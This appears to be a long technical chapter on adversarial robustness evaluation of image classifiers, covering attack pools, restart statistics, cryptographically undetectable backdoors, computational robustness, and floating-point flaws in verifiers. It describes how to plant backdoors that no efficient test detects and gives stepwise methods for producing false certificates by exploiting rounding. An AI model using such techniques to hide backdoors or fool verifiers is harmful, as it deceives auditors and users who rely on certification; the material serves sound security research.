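In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define the attack frontier as the accuracy curve obtained by taking the smallest change that any attack in a pool finds. Running the whole pool takes many queries, so they look for combinations of attacks that come close to the frontier with fewer. Their procedure starts with no attacks. At each step, it gives more queries to whichever attack improves average optimality most per query, until the budget runs out.

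They built these combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The table below compares their results, with 12,000 queries per image, to AutoAttack's. The ℓ1 rule in the first row limits the sum of all pixel shifts.

| Allowed set | Optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | Accuracy at the usual ε at least as low | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack at that ε |
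|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 networks | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest difference was on an ImageNet network under the ℓ2 rule. Its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. Treating AutoAttack's result as the true worst case would have missed at least 48 foolable images in 1,000.

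Under the ℓ∞ rule at ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under the new combination differ by at most half a percentage point on the eight CIFAR-10 networks outside the building set. This is some evidence that AutoAttack is close to the best that current gradient attacks can do under this rule. It is weaker evidence about the true worst case, because both methods include versions of APGD and could miss the same adversarial examples. On eight of the 13 ℓ∞ networks, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, so it found adversarial examples that the new combination missed.

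The same experiments help to interpret the alarms that Pintor and colleagues raised. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, a defence by Stutz and colleagues had 90% accuracy, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. Scionis and colleagues list a defence under the same name with 0% accuracy. For a network by Rebuffi and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on four or five images in ten, depending on the loss. Scionis and colleagues report 61.9% accuracy for a network under that name, both with AutoAttack and with 12,000 queries. If these are the same networks, tested under the same rules, the first alarm revealed a badly failed evaluation, while the problem behind the second had no visible effect on measured accuracy at ε = 8/255.

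The frontier is only the best result in the pool. For every image,

$$\text{true smallest change}\;\le\;\text{frontier}\;\le\;\text{change found by any one attack in the pool}$$

Optimality measures only the gap between the second and third quantities. If every attack in a pool overshot the true smallest change by 12% on every image, which is about the average gap on the small MNIST networks, each attack would still have an optimality of 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient attacks and does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

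To save queries, they also suggest rejecting a new network as less robust if its accuracy after 4,000 queries is already lower than an established network's after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new network's accuracy, so it will still look worse at 12,000. But the established network's measured accuracy is also only an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest allowed attack, and a better attack might lower it further. To prove that the established network is more robust, they would need a certified lower bound on its accuracy.

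### What restarts show

Repeating an attack from random starting points gives a statistical result that doesn't depend on other attacks. Let $p$ be the share of starting points from which the attack would reach an adversarial example. If $n$ independent random starts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on $p$ is about $3/n$, by the same calculation as for $n$ test inputs without a failure.

Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starts for each of their ten images. With that many starts, the limit is about 0.00003, which means that at most about one start in 33,000 would succeed.

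This limits how often the attack works, but an adversarial example may still exist. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes the same distinction for attacks that reword a text to fool a classifier. One successful rewording proves that the classifier is vulnerable. A failed search rules out only the finitely many rewordings it tried, and zero successes in many trials bound the success rate of that search procedure. The paper recommends reporting the search procedure along with any failed search.

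A small example shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose the input has $d$ coordinates, the allowed set is $[-1,1]^d$, and the margin is

$$m(x)=1-10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\min_i x_i-0.8\big)$$

The margin is 1 unless every coordinate is above 0.8. When every coordinate equals 1, the margin is 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so an adversarial example exists for every $d$.

Wherever the margin is 1, its gradient is zero and PGD does not move. PGD succeeds only if every coordinate of its starting point is above 0.8, where small steps raise the smallest coordinate until the margin is negative. Each coordinate of a random start is above 0.8 with probability 0.1, so a start succeeds with probability $0.1^d$. In one dimension, this probability is 10%, and 20 starts all miss with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. In ten dimensions, it is $10^{-10}$, so 100,000 starts have a one in 100,000 chance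 of finding the adversarial example, and a 95% chance would take about 30 billion starts. The probability would be far smaller still in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

Pintor and colleagues' first indicator would detect the zero gradient in this example. A slight slope is enough to prevent that:

$$m(x)=1+0.01\min_i x_i-10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\min_i x_i-0.8\big)$$

Now PGD moves from every start, but it almost always misses the successful attack in which every coordinate equals 1 and the margin is −0.99. Unless all the coordinates begin above 0.8, PGD lowers the smallest one to −1 and stops at a margin of 0.99. None of the six indicators would trigger. Nearly all runs end with exactly the same margin, more steps make no difference, and the loss is smooth around almost every starting point. An unlimited attack also succeeds if it runs long enough, because the margin becomes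 negative once some coordinate is below −100.

This function is artificial, and adversarial training may rarely produce anything like it. But it shows that a search can almost always miss a point with much higher loss even when many restarts give tightly clustered results, as they did on Mądry and colleagues' networks.

### When a finite search becomes a proof

A finite search proves that an input is safe if it covers the allowed set densely enough and there is a limit on how fast the margin can change between tested points. Suppose the margin changes by at most $K$ for each unit of ℓ∞ distance, and every allowed point lies within distance $r$ of a tested one. Then

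$$\min_{x\,\text{allowed}} m(x)\;\ge\;\min_{j} m(x_j)-Kr$$

where the $x_j$ are the tested points. If every tested margin is greater than $Kr$, no allowed input can have a margin of zero or less.

In the first example, $K$ is 10, so $r$ has to be below 0.1 for margins of 1 to count as a proof. Eleven evenly spaced points in each coordinate give $r$ = 1/11. In one dimension, the point nearest the right-hand end is 10/11, where the margin is about −0.09, so this search is certain to find the mistake. If the margin had been 1 at all eleven points, it would have to be at least 0.09 everywhere.

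The difficulty is the number of points. Ten dimensions require $11^{10}$ points, or about 26 billion. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of points would have 3,200 digits.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a similar result for a simplified model in which small changes to a text have a linear effect. For example, if the gaps between the tested changes are at most a tenth of the attacker's budget, a search that finds no attack certifies safety against changes up to 80% of that budget. The number of random samples needed again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But they also show that, in their linear model, it is enough to test a few points along the single most damaging direction. Knowing how the function behaves makes most of the testing unnecessary, which is also why FGSM is exact on a linear classifier.

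The limit $K$ must come from a proof, because estimating it from the tested points would be circular. In the first example, a search that never lands in the corner measures a slope of zero at every point it tests, so the estimate of $K$ would be zero. Lipschitz networks have a known $K$ by design, so testing the original image alone can be enough for them. For ordinary networks, a verifier has to establish what happens between the tested points.

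### Random changes are a different claim

Some evaluations test a network with random changes to its inputs and report how often it fails. A low failure rate is useful if the changes come from something like camera noise, which isn't chosen to make the network fail. It is little evidence that the network can resist an attacker, who can search for a change that causes a failure and needs to find only one.

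In the first example with ten coordinates, the margin is zero or negative only if every coordinate is at least 0.9. A uniformly random point satisfies this with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. An attacker who can read the formula sets every coordinate to 1 and succeeds on the first attempt.

Random shifts can be much weaker than chosen ones, even against a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size $w$, and each input moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. The effects mostly cancel, so the margin typically changes by about $w\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55w\varepsilon$. If the margin is ten times that, the probability of a mistake is below one in $10^{21}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random numbers. An attacker who chooses every direction can make the effects add up to $3072w\varepsilon$,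 about 55 times the typical random change, and can therefore cause a mistake by moving each input less than a fifth of the allowed $\varepsilon$.

Random tests can also miss rare random failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Carlini and colleagues point out that a worst-case attack may find it much sooner, so searching for adversarial examples is useful even to someone who expects only random disturbances.

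Randomized smoothing uses random samples to obtain a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier. The original network could classify a million noisy copies of an image correctly and still be fooled by an adversarial example.

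## Whether any efficient test could settle the matter

Every known check on an attack can miss an adversarial example, and inventing better checks would not always help if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. Under this assumption, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can produce a network in which every input has an adversarial example, and that no efficient test can tell this network from an honestly trained one.

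Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications the company has never seen. But the company could secretly design the classifier so that small changes would get any application approved, then charge applicants to tell them which details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

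### What "no efficient test can tell" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a network and returns it with a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input into a nearby one that the network puts in the opposite class. If the network classified the original input correctly, the nearby one is an adversarial example.

Training uses random numbers, so honest and dishonest training each produce a range of possible networks. A test is any program $T$ that receives a network and outputs 0 or 1. Honest and backdoored networks are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test satisfies

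$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{honest})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{backdoored})=1]\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The term $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$. With a long enough key, an efficient test therefore does practically no better than guessing.

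The definition has a weaker version, in which the test can only submit inputs and get the network's outputs, and a stronger version, in which the test can read every weight.

### A backdoor that opens with a signature

A simple version of the weaker kind uses a checksum. The trainer divides the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ random bits, one per group. The network checks whether the count of non-negative values in each group is odd or even and compares the result with that group's bit. If all $n$ match, the network outputs the attacker's chosen answer instead of its usual one. Anyone who knows the string can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group, but a given input passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n$ = 128, a tester who submits a trillion inputs has less than one chance in $10^{26}$ of triggering the backdoor.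 But anyone who reads the weights can find the string and use it.

A digital signature prevents that. The trainer generates two keys, a secret one for signing messages and a public one for checking signatures. Nobody without the secret key can efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

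Take any two-class network $h$ with labels +1 and −1, and split its input into a main part $w$, a single bit $y$ and a block $\sigma$ of $n$ bits. The backdoored network is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It contains only the public key. To get a chosen label, the attacker sets $y$, signs $(w,y)$ with the secret key and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, an attacker could store $y$ and a 2,048-bit signature in the lowest bits of 2,049 of the 150,528 pixel values. Each value would change by at most one brightness level, half of what the attacker in the pig example was allowed.

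Any input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ must contain a valid signature, so nobody without the secret key can efficiently find one, even with access to all the weights. PGD, AutoAttack and any efficient attack invented later will therefore get practically the same results on both networks. If $h$ has no adversarial examples, all these attacks fail on $\tilde h$ too, although an attacker with the key can fool it on every input.

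Seeing many altered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, because each needs its own signature. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can combine three copies of a network and take a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight then never changes the outcome, so every gradient with respect to the weights is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

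Someone who reads the network's weights may discover this backdoor by recognising the part that checks signatures, but they still cannot use it.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction survives a full inspection, but only in a particular type of network. A network with random Fourier features has one hidden layer and computes

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

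An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the offsets $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output weights $w_i$.

A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector $s$ with few non-zero entries, then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is almost exactly a whole number $k_i$ plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input changes each term to

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+2\pi(k_i+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

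up to a tiny error, because a shift by an odd multiple of π reverses the sign of a cosine. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and the label flips. This works unless the sum was extremely close to zero, which Goldwasser and colleagues exclude by assumption.

The tampered vectors look like ordinary random ones except along the direction of $s$, where they bunch into thin layers, a distribution called "Gaussian pancakes". Detecting the layers without knowing the direction is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The construction assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, solves these lattice problems in the worst case. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption.

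The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient test cannot detect the backdoor, even when given the weights, the data and those random numbers. However, the backdoor's key is easier to steal than a signing key, because subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals it.

A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction, involving only a few variables, along which the data vary unusually widely.

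### What follows for proofs

Suppose somebody has a verifier that is both efficient and sound, and turns it into a test. The test draws a random input, runs the verifier on the network and that input, and outputs 1 if the verifier approves. On a backdoored network, every input has an adversarial example, so a sound verifier never approves, provided that the allowed set includes the changes the backdoor needs. Indistinguishability then gives

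$$\Pr[\text{approves on honest}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{approves on backdoored}]+\mathrm{negl}(n)\;=\;\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The verifier must therefore reject nearly every input on nearly every honest network of the same kind, even if those networks are perfectly robust. A verifier that wrongly approves at most 0.1% of vulnerable inputs can still approve only about 0.1% of inputs on the honest networks.

This conclusion doesn't apply to an exact solver, because an exact solver isn't efficient. Exact solvers were already inefficient on the hardest networks, since exact verification is NP-complete, but the new argument covers nearly all the networks that a given training procedure produces.

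The argument also implies that certified training rules out some backdoors. SortNet's quick Lipschitz check certifies about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images. If a trainer had planted an adversarial example within the allowed set of every image, the check would have certified none of them, and that result would have exposed the backdoor. A trainer could still hide adversarial examples around the images that the check does not certify.

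How much the argument shows about other networks depends on which backdoor it uses. The signature construction applies to every training procedure, but it only defeats verifiers that can do no more than submit inputs to the network. A verifier that reads the weights could reject any network that contains a signature check.

The random-feature construction defeats verifiers with full access, but its honest networks are a poor example of robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key works with far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples require. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Running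 such an attack and checking the result is an efficient test, so the attack must succeed about equally often on honest networks. Those networks are therefore also vulnerable, and a sound verifier should reject them.

A proof that efficient verifiers must miss robust networks requires a training procedure that produces robust networks and a backdoor for that procedure that survives full inspection. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) provides such a backdoor for any training method followed by obfuscation, a rewriting step that hides how a program works. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that obfuscation can be strong enough to make the rewritten versions of any two equally long programs indistinguishable if the programs compute the same function.

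This completes the logical argument but makes the result less relevant, because the honest trainer has to obfuscate the network as well, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical. It is also not very surprising that nobody can verify a network that its maker has deliberately obfuscated.

### Honest trainers and deeper networks

These results all assume a trainer who wants to deceive, so they give no reason to think that ordinary training hides adversarial examples by accident. They affect honest trainers only because a verifier who receives the finished network cannot check where it came from.

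Besides the weights, an honest trainer could give the client a cryptographic proof that the training program ran correctly. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer, because the random-feature backdoor tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only clients who are renting computing power and know exactly which program they want to run, not those who rely on the trainer's expertise.

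The full-access result from 2022 covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights keep their random initial values. Practical image classifiers have many layers, all of which are trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies this restriction and extends the sparse-PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) places the backdoor in the internal features of modern classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the latent-space backdoor withstood several post-training defences, but this is experimental evidence, not a proof that no efficient test could detect it.

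### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot inspect a network reliably can still change it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input, much as randomized smoothing does. If the output of $h$ lies between −1 and 1, and $\bar h$ is its average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then for any two inputs

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\;\le\;\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

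The constant $e\sqrt2$ is about 3.84, so moving the average from −1 to 1 takes a change of at least 0.52σ. This holds for every network, even one designed maliciously. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers only $\bar h$, so it doesn't conflict with the argument about verifiers.

Averaging has two weaknesses against a dishonest trainer. A trainer who knows σ can build a backdoor that uses larger changes, and raising σ to cover them makes the average less accurate. The trainer can also mislabel the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The noisy copies then agree on the wrong answer, and averaging makes that answer stable. Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal this, since the neighbourhood contains a negligible share of all inputs.

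Their own method runs the network on random inputs far from the one in question. For example, suppose a program should add two numbers modulo some fixed number but is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. One can compute $x+y$ by drawing a random number $u$, using the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then using it again to add the results. All three calls are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. A trainer who has corrupted the answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because the procedure is very unlikely to run the program on that sum directly.

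*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that the idea works for classifiers and other predictors when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. The user can remove the backdoor without finding it. But the method depends on knowing what kind of rule produces the correct labels, and nobody knows such a simple rule for photographs.

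### If nobody can find it

If somebody adds the signature backdoor to a robust network and then destroys the secret key, the network's true worst-case loss is high because every input has an adversarial example. Its measured worst-case loss is still low under any attack that anyone could realistically run. Whether "no allowed attack will fool the network" is true depends on whether it means that no damaging change exists or that no attacker can find one.

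Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, develop the second reading by defining robustness through a game. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a test input, and an attacker who can query the classifier tries to return a misclassified input within the allowed distance of the test input. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins much more often than a stated rate. Unlike the first-order conjecture, this definition limits the attacker's computing time but not the method.

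Garg and colleagues also prove that such robustness can exist where ordinary robustness does not. They start with a task on which a classifier makes few mistakes but is easy to fool. They then attach to each input a short signature of that input and the public key for checking it. The new classifier checks the signature first and, if the check fails, reports tampering instead of giving a label.

An efficient attacker who alters the input now needs a new signature and can't forge one. The attacker could get around this by substituting their own public key, so each input stores the key in an error-correcting code, and replacing it would take more changes than the rules allow. Efficient attackers therefore succeed almost only on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature, and so fools the new classifier at least as often as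 the old one if allowed slightly more changes. Another version of the construction, which always returns a label, has an error rate of almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones.

These constructions work only if hard problems exist, and Garg and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable. If unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones on a task whose inputs are easy to generate, then one can generate logic puzzles that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find.

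This kind of robustness may be acceptable because people already rely on it elsewhere. Banks use encryption schemes every day that protect long messages with a short key, though anyone with unlimited time could break them. Certificates that rule out every damaging change, including those no one could find, may be stricter than security requires. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates against efficient attackers only, which might give better bounds for existing defences.

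Limits on computing can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks for which a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class of learning algorithms can find it.

The backdoored loan classifier shows the main danger of relying on attackers' inability to find adversarial examples. Customers and auditors cannot find the classifier's adversarial examples, but the company that sold it can do so by computing a signature. For any one network with such a backdoor, a program with that network's key written into it is an efficient attack. Computational robustness therefore depends on what attackers know as well as on the weights, and no inspection of the network can establish what they know.

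The same problem limits Garg and colleagues' construction, because whoever creates an input also creates its signing key. The scheme could protect photographs if the camera signs them before an attacker gets access, but it could not protect a loan application that the attacker fills in.

Someone could also find a better algorithm. Cryptographers have studied lattice problems intensively, and solving them efficiently would affect much more than image classifiers. There is no comparable evidence that adversarial examples are hard to find for the 4,403 images on which attacks on MadryLab's network have failed. Researchers broke the random-resizing defence with an attack that its designers had considered computationally impossible. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can benefit from computational hardness.

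A network can also have hidden weaknesses even if its trainer is honest. Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix $A$ with far fewer rows than columns. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Every such network has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but finding such a pair is as hard as a lattice problem. These pairs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the fault is that the output changes too little.

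A dishonest trainer can choose a secret vector $z$ of +1s and −1s and then draw $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$, the network then gives nearly the same output on $x$ and $x+z$. In experiments on the first layer alone, where $A$ had 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the length of $Az$ was about $10^{-10}$. Three search algorithms looked for such a vector without knowing $z$, and the best one they found gave a length 200 to 400 million times greater. At such extreme settings, the proof that nobody can detect the tampering no longer applies, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it.

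At milder settings, the proof holds even against tests with unlimited computing time. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, such a test beats guessing by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A buyer therefore has almost no way to tell whether the seller drew $A$ honestly or built it around $z$. A seller who built it around $z$ can produce a colliding pair for every input, whereas nobody knows such a pair if $A$ was drawn honestly.

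## Whether a proof covers the deployed network and the attacks it will meet

A certificate from a sound verifier applies to a mathematical function and a chosen set of input changes. It may not rule out hidden backdoors, because customers run the network as a program on a particular machine, and attackers can use changes outside the chosen set. Either difference can allow an attack to succeed even though the proof is correct.

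### One sum with two results

Computers round most of the numbers they calculate. Single precision, a common format for running neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. A computer that adds 1 to $2^{24}$ in this format rounds the result back down to $2^{24}$. The order of operations therefore matters:

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1$$

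Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1 either way.

A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and different software libraries add them in different orders. Because of rounding, the same network can then give slightly different scores on different machines. Most verifiers don't account for this. They treat the network's arithmetic as exact, though they often use rounded arithmetic for their own calculations.

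### Images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these small differences into an attack on MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against PGD, with an extra penalty that makes verification faster. They then left the networks unchanged and looked for images on which the verifier's proof was false:

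1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just proves it safe, so that changing the brightness by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed image whose margin is almost the smallest possible.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, and keep those that lower the margin the program computes, until the label changes.

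The third step works because, at this scale, rounding affects the scores more than the change in input does. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the network's scores varied irregularly, although no neuron switched between on and off.

The attacks succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the same network. Half of the 64 attacks worked against the Winograd method, which is fast but less accurate, compared with eight of 64 against the most resistant method. Every success disproves a certificate, because the altered image is within the limit and the program misclassifies it.

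All the false proofs were for images that Jia and Rinard had deliberately darkened until the verifier could only just prove them safe. CROWN, a verifier whose looser linear bounds acted as a safety margin, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of building in such a margin by verifying a network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network and a dishonest designer can make it larger. They built a network for which CROWN's proof was false under all five methods. In exact arithmetic, the network's first score is always zero and its second is always 0.0000001, but rounding can lift the first above the second. Multiplying both scores by ten million makes them look normal.

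### A backdoor that the solver rounds away

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a much larger change in behaviour. Their network contains a neuron that computes $\omega-\omega+1$ for a huge weight $\omega$. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, so the verifier treats the neuron as permanently off. Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify with three different solvers on 8,500 versions of a small network containing this neuron, and it gave the wrong answer every time.

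They then used the neuron as a switch in the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed an exact error of 4.38% under attack. The switch turns on when the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, becomes brighter than 0.05. The network then outputs the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. This change is well within the allowed shift of 0.1, so an attacker can fool the network on every image. MIPVerify still reported an error of 4.38%.

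A weight of $10^{17}$ would look suspicious to anyone who read the network's parameters, so Zombori and colleagues showed that a designer can spread it over many layers as smaller weights that multiply together. For example, a product of $2^{54}$ takes typical weights of only about 6.5 across 20 layers, or 2.1 across 50.

Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This did not affect the network's accuracy, but the two huge weights no longer cancel exactly, leaving a remainder far larger than 1. Half of the time, this keeps the switch off permanently, which removes the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works but no longer depends on rounding, and in their test the verifier found it on 98.3% of images. A certifying authority could repeat this with new random changes, or approve only the altered network. The defence is specific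 to this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

### Networks that react to where they run

MIPVerify failed because of its own rounding. Some verifiers avoid this by rounding every bound in the safe direction, but an attacker can still mislead them by exploiting the difference between the exact network and the deployed one.

Suppose a designer adds a neuron that computes $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ to a robust network. The network returns its usual scores if the result is 1 and swaps them if the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so the new network computes the same function as the old one and any proof about the old one still holds. A server using double precision also gets 1, but a device using single precision and adding in the order shown gets 0 and returns the wrong class.

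The proof in this example is correct, and more careful arithmetic inside the verifier would not help. In 2025, attacks that exploit the gap between a full-precision network and its deployment provably misled every sound verifier their designers knew of. Testing accuracy on the deployed device would reveal the simple version, because the network would get nearly everything wrong. A designer could avoid detection by making the swap also depend on a trigger in the input.

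### Checking the checker

Ordinary programming errors can also make a certificate false, as the bug in the library shared by two verifiers did. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in a program by Leino and colleagues that certifies images using a limit on how fast the scores can change.

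The most damaging flaw affected networks with small weights. To estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, the program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the layer's weights and rescaled it, adding $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length each time to avoid dividing by zero. For very small weights, this addition made the estimate far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which hardly affects the network's real sensitivity. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for changes of up to 1.58 in ℓ2 distance, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

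A second flaw made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, however large the allowed change. Such an input lies exactly on the border between classes, so it is about as far from robust as possible. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The third flaw was a rounding error that gave networks with tiny weights a sensitivity of zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that code meets its specification. The program calculates with exact fractions. It starts with an upper bound on each layer's sensitivity and gradually tightens it, so stopping early gives a looser result that is still correct. On MNIST it certified 95.74% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Preparing a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, after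 which each image took about eight milliseconds.

The specification still describes a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

### A certificate that includes rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) first checked whether the gap matters for that certifier, since its conservative bounds might have been loose enough to absorb any rounding. A search found false certificates for all three image networks from the earlier work, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the usual limits, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

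A designer who controls the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added one million to the input of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In single precision, neighbouring numbers close to one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences that determine the label. The network's accuracy barely fell, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the formally verified certifier still approved 9,549 test images. An attack within the limit succeeded on 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued.

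The obvious repair would be to limit how fast the computed scores can change, but no such limit exists. Two inputs can be as close together as the format permits and still round to results a fixed amount apart. Murray instead keeps the limit $K$ for the exact margin $m$ and separately bounds how far the computed margin $\hat m$ can be from it. Let $E_0$ be that bound at the original image $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ the bound for all images within ε of it. Then for every allowed image $x'$,

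$$\hat m(x')\;\ge\; m(x')-E_\varepsilon\;\ge\; m(x)-K\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat m(x)-E_0-K\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon$$

If the last expression is positive for every rival class, the program gives the same label to every allowed image.

The two error bounds come from tracking rounding error through the network. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to a known factor, and adds some of its own. Summing $n$ products in a format with relative rounding error $u$ can cause a relative error of about $nu$, whatever the order of addition. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, $nu$ is about 0.0002 in single precision. The bound is useless in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, because $nu$ is 1.5.

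The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Its cost in certified accuracy varied:

| Dataset | ℓ2 limit | Assuming exact arithmetic | Including rounding | Including rounding, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The extra measurements come from running the network in double precision before deployment, which shows how large its internal values really get.

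The drop on CIFAR-10 is so large because the rounding bound grows with the size of the whole image, while the certificate covers only a small change to it. A typical CIFAR-10 image is 207 times as large as the largest change the certificate covers. On a handwriting task where that ratio was 35, the drop was less than one percentage point for a network with the same architecture.

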